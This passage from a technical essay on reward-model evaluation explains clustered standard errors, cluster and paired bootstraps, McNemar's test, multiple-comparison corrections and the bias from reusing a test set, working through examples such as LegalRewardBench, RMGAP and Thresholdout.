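where the sum covers every two different items i and j in the same cluster. If items in a cluster tend to be right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

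A simpler method gives almost the same number. It squares the difference between the actual and expected number of correct pairs in each cluster, adds up the squares, takes the square root and divides by n. If a model gets all 14 pairs right on fourteen questions and 7 of 14 on the other six, its accuracy is 238 out of 280, or 85%. The expected number is then 11.9 per question, so fourteen questions are 2.1 above it and six are 4.9 below. The squares add up to 205.8, and √205.8/280 = 0.051. The interval is therefore ±10.0 points instead of ±4.2.

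Miller computed both standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The last column below gives the ρ implied by his ratios, assuming clusters of equal size.

| Benchmark | What a cluster shares | Questions per cluster | Clustered error ÷ naive error | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | A passage of text | 16.4 | 3.05 | 0.54 |
| MGSM | One maths problem, in ten languages | 10.0 | 1.88 | 0.28 |
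| RACE-H | A passage of text | 3.3 | 1.10 | 0.09 |

DROP and RACE-H both ask several questions about a passage, yet their correlations differ by a factor of six, so it is risky to borrow a value from another benchmark just because its format is similar. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) found an even wider range. ρ was 0.74 for maths problems generated from the same template (after averaging each problem over 16 attempts), but typically about 0.03 for programming tasks from the same software repository.

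### LegalRewardBench with a wider interval

Nobody has published ρ for LegalRewardBench, so the table below shows the interval for several assumed values. The fourth column gives the number of independent pairs that would carry as much information as the 280. The last column gives the Wilson interval calculated with that number in place of n.

| Assumed ρ | Similar to | Design effect | Equivalent independent pairs | Plain interval | Wilson interval |
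|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent pairs | 1.0 | 280 | ±4.2 | 80.4% to 88.7% |
| 0.03 | Tasks from one repository | 1.4 | 201 | ±4.9 | 79.4% to 89.3% |
| 0.1 | RACE-H | 2.3 | 122 | ±6.3 | 77.6% to 90.3% |
| 0.3 | MGSM | 4.9 | 57 | ±9.3 | 73.6% to 92.0% |
| 0.54 | DROP | 8.0 | 35 | ±11.8 | 69.8% to 93.3% |

Values between 0.1 and 0.3 seem reasonable for pairs that share a question and often a response, but this range is a judgment. The paper lists per-pair outputs among its released materials, so anyone who matches them to their questions can estimate the value instead.

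The paper's main result still holds with wider intervals, because the untrained model scored 59.3% on the same pairs, far below even the widest interval in the table.

Adding more pairs per question would barely narrow the interval. At ρ = 0.3, even an unlimited number of pairs from the same 20 questions would leave it at ±8.6 points. Spreading the same 280 pairs over 40 questions, with seven pairs each, would narrow it to ±7.0 points.

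The 280 pairs may also mix two different tests. Franzone and colleagues report 91.7% accuracy on the 156 test pairs alone. If this is the same model, it got about 77% of the 124 validation pairs right. If the pairs were independent and came from one population, a 15-point gap would be more than three standard errors and very unlikely to arise by chance. Correlation within questions would make the gap less surprising, but a simpler explanation is that the team prepared the two sets differently. It rewrote responses so that chosen and rejected ones had similar lengths, and it logged computing time for this step on the training and test pairs but not on the validation pairs. If the validation pairs kept their original responses, the 85.0% averages an easier test and a harder one, and separate figures would be more informative.

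### Resampling whole questions

The cluster bootstrap is the resampling counterpart of Miller's formula. It is also useful for quantities with no simple formula, such as a median or an average over categories.

1. Group the test pairs by source example, such as the prompt or question. Suppose this gives G clusters.
2. Draw G clusters at random with replacement, and keep every pair in each cluster drawn. If a cluster comes up twice, include all its pairs twice.
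3. Divide the number of correct pairs in the resample by the number of pairs in it. When clusters differ in size, the total changes from one resample to the next.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

*IdeaAMBIG* (2026), a benchmark of gaps in descriptions of research ideas, uses this procedure with code repositories, papers and projects as the clusters. The Python library *evalci* (2026) provides it as a function. If the analysis uses cluster labels after resampling, each copy of a cluster needs its own label, or the software will merge the copies into one large cluster.

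*IdeaAMBIG* also reports source-balanced estimates, to check whether a few sources with many items dominate the result. For a reward model, the simplest version is to compute accuracy for each prompt and average the results, so that a prompt with 36 pairs counts no more than a prompt with one. This average measures how well the model does on a typical prompt instead of a typical pair. The confidence interval has to match whichever accuracy figure the developer reports.

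Some researchers use a hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples clusters and then resamples the items within each one. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as more conservative than the ordinary cluster bootstrap. The ordinary version already captures variation within clusters, because that variation affects each cluster's total.

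Another option is a mixed-effects model, which gives each cluster its own random shift in difficulty and estimates the size of these shifts from the data. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that this recovers the same within-cluster covariance as Miller's sum if every two items in a cluster have the same correlation. Comparisons between ranked responses don't quite fit that assumption, because A–B and A–C share a response while A–B and C–D do not.

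### With only twenty clusters

Cluster methods estimate variation from the differences between clusters, so they are unreliable when there are few clusters. Qiu tested this by repeatedly drawing 100 maths problems from different numbers of templates and checking how often a nominal 95% interval contained the model's accuracy on the full pool.

| Templates × problems per template | Interval that treats problems as independent | Cluster bootstrap |
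|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 51% | 85% |

With 20 templates, the cluster bootstrap's intervals were slightly too narrow but far better than those that ignored the clusters. With programming tasks from only two repositories, its coverage was 53%. With one repository, coverage was zero because every resample contained the same data.

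A rough calculation gives the same 93% coverage for 20 equal clusters whose averages follow a bell curve. The bootstrap underestimates the variance by a factor of 19/20 and does not account for uncertainty in the variance estimate. With G clusters, a simple correction for the clustered standard error is to multiply the variance by G/(G − 1) and use the t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom. For 20 clusters, the t distribution replaces the multiplier 1.96 with 2.09. In the example with fourteen perfect questions and six half-right ones, the full correction would widen the interval from ±10.0 to ±11.0 points.

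This correction may not be enough when clusters differ in size or when a few of them contain most of the errors. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered CLT intervals also contain the true value less often than they should when data is scarce, and they prefer a Bayesian model of the clusters. *GYROval* (2026), which studies cultural values in language models, cites a standard minimum of about 50 clusters. It puts the actual false positive rate of nominal 5% tests at 8% to 12% when there are 11 to 20 clusters. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) uses a lower threshold, advising a correction below 30 clusters. It had 22 clusters and used a wild cluster bootstrap, which randomly flips the signs of whole clusters' residuals. This raised the p-value from 0.0002 to 0.0018.

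Standard errors are even less reliable when one outcome is rare. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) resampled 20 test items to study how often models comply with harmful requests. For one effect, the ordinary p-value was 0.025 and the bootstrap p-value was 0.18, even though the effect kept the same sign in 99.5% of the resamples. In a few resamples, almost all the outcomes were the same, which made the standard errors unstable. The same problem could arise for a reward model with 98% accuracy on 20 questions, since all its errors might come from one or two questions.

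The best remedy is more questions, and the next best is to estimate ρ from other data. Qiu estimated ρ from a separate pilot set and widened the ordinary interval by the square root of the resulting design effect. Coverage returned to between 93% and 98% in the tests with fewer templates than problems. LegalRewardBench would allow a similar estimate. Trained models can't provide a fair one on the 80 training questions, but a model that has trained on none of the pairs could score all 1,220, so ρ could be estimated from 100 questions instead of 20.

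That estimate would only be a guide, because ρ depends on the model as well as the data. Qiu found that ρ mostly ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 across 129 programming systems. Training could also change ρ, for example by fixing the errors on most questions but leaving a few on which the model still fails completely.

### Pairs that belong to several groups

A preference pair can share its prompt with some pairs, its annotator with others and its generating model with still others. Before adjusting for all of these, a developer has to decide which would change in a new sample. Qiu illustrates this with 500 maths problems divided into 35 cells by subject and difficulty. Scores spread almost three times as widely when each test drew a different selection of cells as when every test kept the same mix. The ordinary confidence interval covered the true score 58% of the time with the changing selection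 and 99% of the time with the fixed mix. If a benchmark always contains fixed shares of chat, code and safety prompts, the developer should therefore treat these as fixed categories and resample prompts within each one.

Prompts and annotators are often both samples from larger populations. In the MultiPref design described earlier, the test set has about 1,700 annotations from about 45 new annotators on about 1,065 new prompts, which is about 37 annotations per annotator and fewer than two per prompt. If the correlation is 0.3 within prompts and only 0.02 within annotators, prompts add about 17% to the variance and annotators about 72%, because even a tiny correlation has a large effect over 37 judgments. Clustering by prompt alone would therefore miss most of the added variance.

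Two-way clustering handles this by computing the clustered variance three times:

V = V(by prompt) + V(by annotator) − V(by prompt and annotator together)

The last term clusters annotations only if they share both the prompt and the annotator. Without it, the formula would count the covariance between those annotations twice. In small samples, the result can be lower than one of the first two terms, or even negative. It is then safer to use the larger of the first two terms.

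A crossed bootstrap serves the same purpose by resampling prompts with replacement and, separately, annotators with replacement. It weights each annotation by the product of the two counts, so if a prompt is drawn three times and an annotator twice, that annotator's judgment on that prompt counts six times. The interval again comes from the percentiles of the weighted accuracy across resamples, and it tends to be somewhat too wide.

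*RMGAP* shows how hard it can be to guess the effect of overlapping groups. Each of its 1,097 instances has four responses in different styles and twelve prompts, three for each style. For each prompt, one response is right and the other three are wrong, which gives 36 comparisons per instance and 39,492 in total. The best model gets about 70% of them right. The interval for its accuracy would be ±0.45 points if the comparisons were independent, and ±2.7 points if all 36 comparisons in an instance always succeeded or failed together.

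However, some of the correlations in *RMGAP* are negative. Response A is the correct choice over response B when the prompt asks for style A, and the wrong choice when it asks for style B. A reward model that ignores the requested style and always ranks the four responses in the same order therefore gets exactly 18 of the 36 comparisons right in every instance, so its clustered standard error is zero. A real reward model responds to style to some extent, and it will usually get rewordings of the same prompt right or wrong together, which creates positive correlations. Finding out which effect is stronger requires the per-comparison results.

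The generating models are harder to account for. Seven language models wrote the responses in *RMGAP*, and each comparison involves two responses. If every comparison used two different models and all combinations were equally common, two randomly chosen comparisons would have a 52% chance of sharing at least one model. No resampling method can produce a trustworthy interval from seven groups that overlap this much. It is better to treat the seven models as fixed, report accuracy for each, and say that the interval covers new prompts but not responses from new language models.

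When language models label the test pairs, the labeling model also adds variation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a finding that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. The finding comes from *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), whose current version gives 53% to 70% for two applications, safety and political ideology. At those rates, the corrected standard errors are 2.1 to 3.3 times the naive ones.

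These figures come from the choice of judge model and the wording of its instructions, not from related pairs, so they are not a general correction for reward models. In Messing's safety data, differences between three judge models account for 44% of the variance, and adding test items doesn't reduce this part of the error. In a simulation based on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two responses, the coverage of a single-judge interval fell to 78% at 2,000 comparisons because the interval narrowed around that judge's own average.

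Messing's correction applies to a reward model if one language model labelled the test set and the accuracy claim is meant to hold for other judges too. The effect of the choice of judge looks small for LegalRewardBench. GPT-OSS-120B provided the labels, and when Franzone and colleagues repeated the labelling with three other models, 148 of the 156 test pairs kept the same preferred response.

### What the interval leaves out

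Accounting for clustering can widen a confidence interval, but it does not correct an accuracy estimate inflated by leakage. The reward model in an earlier example scored 75% on a leaky test set and would score 65% on new prompts. With 2,000 independent test pairs, its interval would run from 73.1% to 76.9%, and more test data with the same leakage would narrow the interval around 75%.

Biased labels cause the same problem, because the interval is for the reward model's agreement with the labels. The four labeling models for LegalRewardBench could make the same mistakes about criminal law, and the paper says that agreement among them does not replace validation by legal experts.

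Selecting a configuration by its test score also shifts the centre of the confidence interval, usually upwards. Franzone and colleagues tried eleven training configurations on the test split of ContextualJudgeBench, a general benchmark for answers based on retrieved documents, and kept the one with the highest score. An interval computed afterwards for that configuration doesn't account for the other ten they tried.

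Finally, the interval describes one trained model, not the method that produced it. The team trained its final model with three random seeds. The three runs scored 72.7%, 71.6% and 71.9% on ContextualJudgeBench, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The Wilson interval for the first run is 67.9% to 76.9%, or about ±4.5 points, and adding the variation between seeds would widen it only to about ±4.7. But three runs are too few to estimate that variation precisely, and a true standard deviation anywhere from 0.3 to 3.6 points would be consistent with them. The team tested all three models on the same 373 pairs, so averaging over seeds does not reduce the error from the choice of test pairs.

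## Comparing reward models on the same pairs

Separate confidence intervals are a poor guide to which of two reward models is better. Suppose model A gets 760 of 1,000 independent test pairs right and model B gets 740. Their 95% intervals, 73.4% to 78.6% and 71.3% to 76.7%, overlap for more than half their length. The test may still distinguish the models, depending on how often they make the same mistakes, which the intervals don't show.

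### Why overlapping intervals mislead

Checking whether two models' 95% confidence intervals overlap would be too strict a test for a difference in accuracy even if each model had its own test set. The intervals stop overlapping only when the gap between the two accuracies exceeds 1.96 × (SE_A + SE_B). For independent estimates, a gap is significant at the 5% level once it exceeds 1.96 × √(SE_A² + SE_B²), which is about 30% smaller when the two standard errors are equal.

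*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs in which the chosen response meets one user's particular needs and the rejected response avoids them. On questions about society and culture, Skywork's 8B reward model scored 72.0% (69.2% to 74.6%) and InternLM2's 20B model scored 67.3% (64.5% to 70.1%). The two confidence intervals overlap by about a point, but the unpaired interval for the difference, 0.8 to 8.6 points, excludes zero.

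Ma and colleagues give separate Wilson intervals for six reward models in three domains. They conclude from these that the rankings are statistically robust, but this holds for only part of the ranking. The smallest InternLM2 model is clearly the least accurate of the six, because its interval lies below all the others in every domain. But the intervals overlap in 27 of the 45 comparisons within domains. The unpaired interval for the difference excludes zero in about six of those 27, and for the other 21 or so, the published figures are not enough to tell which model is more accurate.

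The intervals give even less support to the paper's main claim, that benchmark accuracy predicts how well a reward model works in practice. Across the six models, the rank correlation between accuracy and results after reinforcement learning was 0.37, and a random ordering does at least that well about a quarter of the time. More test pairs would not help, because the sample size for this correlation is the number of reward models. The small InternLM2 model came second in both practical tests, although its low accuracy is the best-established result in the ranking.

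### The difference on each pair

When both models have scored the same pairs, the right quantity to analyze is the difference on each pair. It is +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 if they agree. Pairs that are hard for both models lower both accuracies but leave the difference unchanged. If b is the number of pairs that only A gets right and c the number that only B gets right, the difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n, with a standard error of

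SE(paired) = √( [(b + c)/n − (b − c)²/n²] / n )

Suppose A alone is right on 70 of the 1,000 pairs and B alone is right on 50. The standard error is √(0.1196/1000), or 1.09 points, so the difference is 2.0 ± 2.1 points. The unpaired formula gives ± 3.8 points. The table shows how much the conclusion can change while the accuracies stay at 76% and 74%.

| Only A right | Only B right | 95% interval for the difference | McNemar's exact p-value |
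|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 15 | 0.6 to 3.4 points | 0.007 |
| 70 | 50 | −0.1 to 4.1 points | 0.08 |
| 198 | 178 | −1.8 to 5.8 points | 0.33 |

The last row shows roughly what happens if the models' mistakes are unrelated, and its interval matches the unpaired one. Reward models usually get many of the same pairs wrong, so the unpaired interval is usually too wide.

Readers can also get the paired standard error from summary figures if a paper reports the correlation between the two models' outcomes. Miller gives the relation

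SE(paired)² = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation

and recommends publishing the correlation along with the difference and its standard error. In the example with 70 and 50 disagreements, the correlation is 0.68.

### Related pairs, resampling and McNemar's test

The paired standard error assumes that the test pairs are independent and that there are enough disagreements for the bell curve to be a good approximation. If several pairs share a prompt, the developer should use the clustered form. With d for the difference on one pair and d̄ for the average difference,

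SE(clustered)² = (1/n²) Σ over prompts of [Σ over the prompt's pairs of (d − d̄)]²

This assumes only that the prompts are independent, though it needs dozens of them to be reliable. Suppose the 1,000 pairs come from 250 prompts with four pairs each, and the disagreements come in twos: A alone gets two pairs right on each of 35 prompts, and B alone gets two right on each of 25. The interval then widens from ± 2.1 to ± 3.0 points. A single response that one model scores badly could easily produce this pattern. The width of the interval depends on how the differences between the models correlate within a prompt. This correlation may be much weaker than the correlation between one model's outcomes, because a prompt that is hard for both models does not affect the difference.

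The paired bootstrap resamples the test pairs with replacement, keeps both models' outcomes on each pair together, and recomputes the difference each time. In the example, it gives almost the same interval as the formula. Like the formula, it assumes that pairs are independent, so when pairs are related, the developer should resample whole prompts, as in the cluster bootstrap. Drawing a separate resample for each model is an easy mistake that produces the unpaired interval.

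McNemar's exact test uses only the pairs on which the models disagree. If the models are equally accurate, each disagreement is as likely to favor A as B. The p-value is the probability that 120 fair coin tosses split at least as unevenly as 70 to 50, which is about 0.08. The test doesn't rely on a normal approximation, so it suits comparisons with few disagreements, but it does assume that the pairs are independent. It gives no confidence interval, so a paper should also report the difference in accuracy with its interval.

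The *evalci* library runs the exact version of McNemar's test when the models disagree on fewer than 25 pairs, and a chi-squared approximation otherwise. It also offers a permutation test that randomly flips the sign of each pair's difference. This assumes that the two models are interchangeable if neither is better. When outcomes are only right or wrong, the permutation test is equivalent to McNemar's exact test. It is more useful for reward models because it can handle score ties that count as one half, as well as related pairs if the developer flips all the differences for a prompt together.

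### How many pairs a comparison needs

A difference that fails a significance test may still be real, because the test may have had little chance of detecting it. That chance is called power, and 80% is the usual target. If the models disagree on a share q of the pairs and the true difference is δ, a 5% two-sided test needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (q − δ²) / δ²

independent pairs to reach 80% power. This is Miller's sample-size formula applied to right-or-wrong outcomes. With 12% disagreement, detecting a one-point difference takes about 9,400 pairs and a two-point difference about 2,350. The test with 1,000 pairs would therefore detect a true two-point difference only about 45% of the time.

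If RewardBench's 2,985 pairs were independent and its score were a plain average, the smallest difference it could reliably detect at this level of disagreement would be about 1.8 points. Detecting the half-point changes seen after the Skywork data was cleaned would require nearly 38,000 pairs.

Comparing closely related models takes fewer pairs because the models disagree less often. If they disagree on 5% of pairs, detecting a one-point difference takes about 3,900 pairs. If the pairs are related, the required number is multiplied by the design effect of the differences. With six pairs per prompt and a correlation of 0.1 between differences, the design effect is 1.5, so the 9,400 pairs become 14,100, from 2,350 prompts.

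A developer can estimate q by running both models on a few hundred pairs that will not be in the final test. Without that estimate, a developer can easily plan for far too many pairs. The default power calculation in *evalci* treats the two accuracies as independent proportions, and it gives about 29,000 pairs per model to detect a one-point difference at 75% accuracy. Its simulation option accounts for the same pairs being easy or hard for both models.

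Some reward models write out their reasoning before choosing, and may choose differently if they judge the same pair again. Averaging several attempts per pair reduces this noise. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one attempt to ten lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The attempts for each pair must be averaged before computing the standard error, because they are not new test pairs.

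### Testing one model before and after a change

A paired test can also compare one reward model's results on the same pairs before and after the text is changed. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, tested 26 reward models this way on pairs from RM-Bench, using ten kinds of change, such as typing errors in the prompt or a translation of the responses. They used the logistic function to convert each pair's score difference into a probability for the chosen response, then used a sign-flipping permutation test to check whether the average probability had fallen.

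This design can show that a particular change makes a particular model less confident in the right answer, but not that it makes the model less accurate. Confidence can fall on every pair while the model still scores the same response higher in each.

If an effect is significant for one reward model but not for another, that doesn't show that the second is more robust. When Zang and colleagues added a random username to the prompts in the chat category, the effect was significant for one Skywork model, with a size of 0.170, but not for UltraRM-13b, with a size of 0.174. To compare the two models, a researcher would compute how much each model's confidence fell on each pair, subtract one fall from the other, and test whether the average difference is zero. Even then, the scale of the scores matters, because doubling all of a model's scores changes its confidence but not its accuracy. Comparing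 the changes in accuracy avoids that problem.

### Test pairs and training runs

Like the interval for a single model, all these intervals describe finished models, not the methods that produced them. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the data and the initial values of the final layer, so a different random seed gives a somewhat different model. This variation matters when claiming that one training method is better than another, but not when choosing between two finished models.

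On lifestyle questions, a personalized Bradley–Terry model that Ma and colleagues built on a 3B language model scored 71.2%, while one built on an 8B model scored 57.5%. The gap of 13.6 points is far larger than sampling error on 989 pairs can explain, so the first model is better on this kind of question. Ma and colleagues also argue that size matters less for personalization than how adaptable and data-efficient the model is. One accuracy figure for each model is weak evidence for that, because one bad training run could produce the same gap.

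If each method's accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation s, and the developer trains R models with each method, the standard error for a claim about the methods is roughly

SE(methods)² = SE(paired)² + 2s²/R

If s is 0.6 points, as it was across LegalRewardBench's three seeds, the interval in the main example widens from ± 2.1 to ± 2.7 points with one run per method. With five runs per method it is about ± 2.3, and beyond that only more test pairs would narrow it much. These figures treat s as known. If the developer estimates s from three runs of each method, the multiplier for the part of the interval due to variation between runs rises from 1.96 to 2.78.

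He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, measured both kinds of uncertainty. Their method trains a language model to explain in words why a reward model preferred one response to another. They trained it with three seeds and compared each version with GPT-4o on the same 300 response pairs, using a paired bootstrap. One measure was how often the explanations let a reader predict the reward model's choice:

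| Training run | Advantage over GPT-4o (points) | 95% interval from the paired bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 | 6.6 to 13.2 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 5.0 to 11.9 |
| 3 | 9.5 | 6.4 to 12.7 |

The advantage varied between seeds with a standard deviation of only 0.75 points, so most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of response pairs. These results are good evidence that the training method beats GPT-4o at explaining this one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, on similar pairs. But an unusually favorable set of 300 pairs would have helped all three versions, so the three intervals are not independent confirmations. GPT-4o's results also seem to come from a single run, since subtracting the advantage from each version's explanation-quality score always gives the same GPT-4o score. The design would suit a comparison of two ways of training reward models if the researchers repeated the training for both.

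### More than two models

Comparing more models increases the chance of reporting a difference that isn't real. Six models give 15 pairwise comparisons, and each has a 5% chance of looking significant when there is no real difference. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, an August 2026 proposal, simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. At least one of the six comparisons between those models came out significant in 19% of the simulations. Independent tests would have given 26%, but comparisons that share a model tend to produce false positives together.

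Holm's correction keeps the chance of making any false claim at 5% or below, however the tests are related. With m comparisons, the developer sorts the p-values and checks the smallest against 0.05/m, the next against 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The Bonferroni correction is simpler because it checks every p-value against 0.05/m, but it is never more powerful than Holm's.

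The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of significant results that are false. With m comparisons, it finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05k/m, and declares the k comparisons with the smallest p-values significant. Its guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively related in a particular way, a condition that pairwise comparisons between models may not meet. Zang and colleagues use a version that relaxes the threshold for groups of tests in which more of the effects appear to be real.

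The 2026 proposal also tested six small language models on 1,497 shared exam questions. Five of the 15 paired comparisons had p-values below 0.05, and three remained significant after Holm's correction. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which would have kept all five, is reasonable for deciding which models to study further, but Holm's is better for a published claim that one model beats another.

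The correction has to cover every comparison the developer made, including those that don't appear in the paper. *evalci* (2026) reanalyzes a published table of nine language models on 14,042 exam questions and corrects for all 36 comparisons, although it discusses only the eight between neighbors in the ranking. Three of those eight gaps, between 0.8 and 1.3 points, are significant without Holm's correction but not with it. They might be significant in a corrected paired test, but the reanalysis had to be unpaired because the results for individual questions are not public. A developer who decides in advance to compare five new models only with the current one needs to correct for five comparisons instead of all 15 among the six.

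The proposal recommends first using a single repeated-measures analysis of variance to test whether any of the models differ. This test accounts for differences in difficulty between questions. On the six language models it gave a p-value of 0.0005, compared with 0.013 for an analysis that ignored which question each answer belonged to. For right-or-wrong outcomes, the paper advises confirming the result with a rank-based test.

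The proposal is less suitable for reward models for two reasons. First, it uses a standard error of 1.3 points for every comparison, although the separate paired errors ranged from 1.1 for two versions of the same model to 1.4 for two unrelated models. Reward models from one training project can be much more alike than those two versions. Second, it assumes that a cluster of related questions is harder or easier by the same amount for every model. That effect cancels when one model's score is subtracted from another's, and the proposal treats the remaining differences as independent. In the earlier example where disagreements came in twos, this would give about ± 2.1 points instead of ± 3.0.

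For preference pairs that share prompts, I would use clustered paired comparisons with Holm's correction, which is valid without an overall test first. If a developer picks the best of many models on a test set, the winner's accuracy on that same set is biased upward. Corrections for multiple comparisons don't remove this bias.

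## Using the same test set many times

Suppose a developer trains 20 reward models and tests each one on the same 1,000 independent pairs. No training row leaks into the test, and every model has a true accuracy of 70%. The measured accuracies still vary by chance, with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/1000), or 1.45 percentage points. If the developer keeps the model with the highest score, they will probably report about 72.7% for a model that gets 70% of new pairs right.

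### The best of k candidates

If k equally good candidates make unrelated mistakes, the best score is too high by an average of

bias = c(k) × SE

where c(k) is the expected value of the largest of k draws from a standard bell curve. It is 1.87 for 20 candidates and 2.51 for 100, so the best score is 2.7 points too high with 20 candidates and 3.6 with 100. The bias then grows slowly, reaching only 4.7 points with 1,000 candidates. A candidate is anything the developer compares by test accuracy, such as a data mixture, a random seed or a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training).

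The usual confidence interval doesn't account for choosing the highest-scoring of many candidates on the same test set. With 20 candidates, the winner's 95% interval lies entirely above its true accuracy about 40% of the time, and with 100 candidates about 92% of the time.

Real candidates usually make many of the same mistakes, which makes the bias smaller. As in a paired comparison, luck that all the candidates share, such as an unusually easy test set, cancels out. If the correlation between any two candidates' outcomes is ρ, the bias shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). For equally accurate candidates that disagree on a share q of the pairs, this works out as

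bias = c(k) × √(q/2n)

which is convenient because q is easy to count. The table applies the formula to 1,000 pairs and a true accuracy of 70%.

| Pairs on which two candidates disagree | Correlation | Bias, best of 20 | Bias, best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42% (unrelated mistakes) | 0 | 2.7 points | 3.6 points |
| 12% | 0.71 | 1.4 points | 1.9 points |
| 5% | 0.88 | 0.9 points | 1.3 points |
| 2% | 0.95 | 0.6 points | 0.8 points |

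Neighbouring checkpoints from one training run may disagree on very few pairs, in which case picking the best of them on the test set inflates the reported accuracy only slightly. Reward models built from different base models or training data will disagree more often.

The bias is also smaller when the candidates differ in true accuracy. Suppose the true accuracies of 20 candidates with unrelated mistakes have a standard deviation of one point. The winner's true accuracy will be about 1.1 points above the candidates' average, and its test score will overstate that accuracy by 2.2 points instead of 2.7. Choosing by test accuracy is therefore a sensible way to find a good model, but it is a mistake to report the winning score as that model's accuracy.

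### Why a bootstrap around the winner keeps the bias

An ordinary bootstrap resamples only the winning model's outcomes, so its results centre on the inflated 72.7%. It does not repeat the step that caused the bias, which was choosing among the 20 models.

A developer who has kept every model's outcomes can estimate the bias from choosing the best model. They resample the pairs, find the best model in each resample, and record how far its resampled score exceeds its score on the full test set. When the candidates are equally good, however, this recovers only about 71% of the bias on average, or 1.9 of the 2.7 points. Models that scored high by chance in the original test also tend to score high in the resamples, so chance has less influence on which model comes out best than it had the first time.

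Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, reduce this problem by drawing smaller resamples, in which chance matters more. Their method works as follows for N test items:

1. Draw m items with replacement, where m is N to the power 0.9. For 1,000 pairs, m is 501.
2. Find the model with the highest score on those m items, and subtract its score on all N items from that score.
3. Repeat thousands of times and average the differences.
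4. Multiply the average by √(m/N), because smaller samples exaggerate the bias, and subtract the result from the winner's original score.

In the example with 20 models, this would recover about 2.2 of the 2.7 points. The proof assumes independent items, so a developer whose test pairs are related should resample whole prompts.

Xu and colleagues tested the correction on 14 language-model benchmarks by choosing the best model on half the items and scoring it on the other half. Averaged across benchmarks, the correction reduced the error in the winner's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points. On the full benchmarks, it lowered the top score by 0.09 to 3.86 points, with the largest correction on a benchmark of only 50 items. None of the 14 benchmarks ranks reward models. The method can also overcorrect when the true differences between models are about as large as the noise.

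### When each result shapes the next attempt

The calculations so far assume a fixed list of candidates, which the developer could have written down before seeing any scores. In practice, developers use each result to decide what to try next. Statisticians call these choices adaptive, and such choices can produce a much larger bias than a fixed list does.

Suppose a developer tests 20 data filters one at a time on the same 1,000 pairs. None of the filters changes the model's true accuracy, but each changes the model's verdict on 5% of the pairs, so the measured effect of a filter has a standard error of 0.7 points. By luck, about ten filters will seem to help, by an average of 0.56 points. If the developer keeps only the best filter, the expected false gain is 1.3 points. If they combine the ten that seemed to help and the effects on the test set add up, the false gain is 5.6 points.

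*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an extreme version of this. On a preference benchmark, an attacker would submit k lists of random guesses, keep those that scored at least 50%, and take their majority vote on each pair. Each kept list agrees with the test labels slightly more often than chance, and voting adds up these small advantages, but the vote is still no better than chance on new pairs. The table compares this attack with picking the best random list, for a test set of 1,000 pairs.

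| Scores the attacker sees | Best single list | Majority vote | True accuracy of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54% | 57% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 71% | 50% |

The bias grows roughly as √(log k/n) for a fixed list of candidates and as √(k/n) for the attack. Only the attacker's last step depends on the scores, so a single adaptive step is enough to cause the faster growth. Averaging the reward models that did best on a test set, and then testing the average on that same set, is a mild version of the same procedure, although no honest developer would submit random guesses as the attacker does.

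### Limiting what the test set reveals

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a reusable holdout, which lets developers test many adaptively chosen models on the same data. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, keeps the holdout data hidden and adds random noise at several points:

1. The data's owner sets a threshold, such as one point, and a budget B, and adds noise to the threshold.
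2. For each model, the algorithm computes accuracy on the training data and on the holdout data.
3. If the two differ by less than the threshold, to which the algorithm adds fresh noise for each model, it returns the training accuracy. The developer learns only that the two figures are close.
4. Otherwise it returns the holdout accuracy plus noise, draws new noise for the threshold and reduces the budget by one.
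5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The noise limits how much any single holdout example can influence an answer, so the developer can't gradually work out the labels. With high probability, every answer is within a chosen tolerance of the model's true accuracy until B models have overfit the training data. The number of models tested can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set. The guarantee assumes that the holdout examples are independent draws from one population and that nobody learns about them in any other way. For preference data, one example could be a whole prompt, with the model's accuracy on that prompt's pairs as its score.

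The proof requires far more data than reward-model tests have. The published formula requires about 55 million holdout examples to guarantee answers within five points for 100 models, with a budget of ten and 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues chose simple constants over tight ones, so the algorithm may work with much less data, but the guarantee would not then apply.

Another difficulty is that large reward models memorize training pairs. Their training accuracy is therefore often well above their holdout accuracy, and nearly every test would use up some of the budget. The theorem allows any initial estimate, so the developer could use accuracy on a separate validation set instead of training accuracy.

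The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's own proposal, is simpler and adds no noise. It protects only the best score so far, which is what a leaderboard displays:

1. Choose a step size, such as one point.
2. Score each new submission on the hidden test data.
3. If it beats the displayed best score by more than the step, display the new score, rounded to a multiple of the step.
4. Otherwise, show the old best score again, so that the developer learns nothing about how close the submission came.

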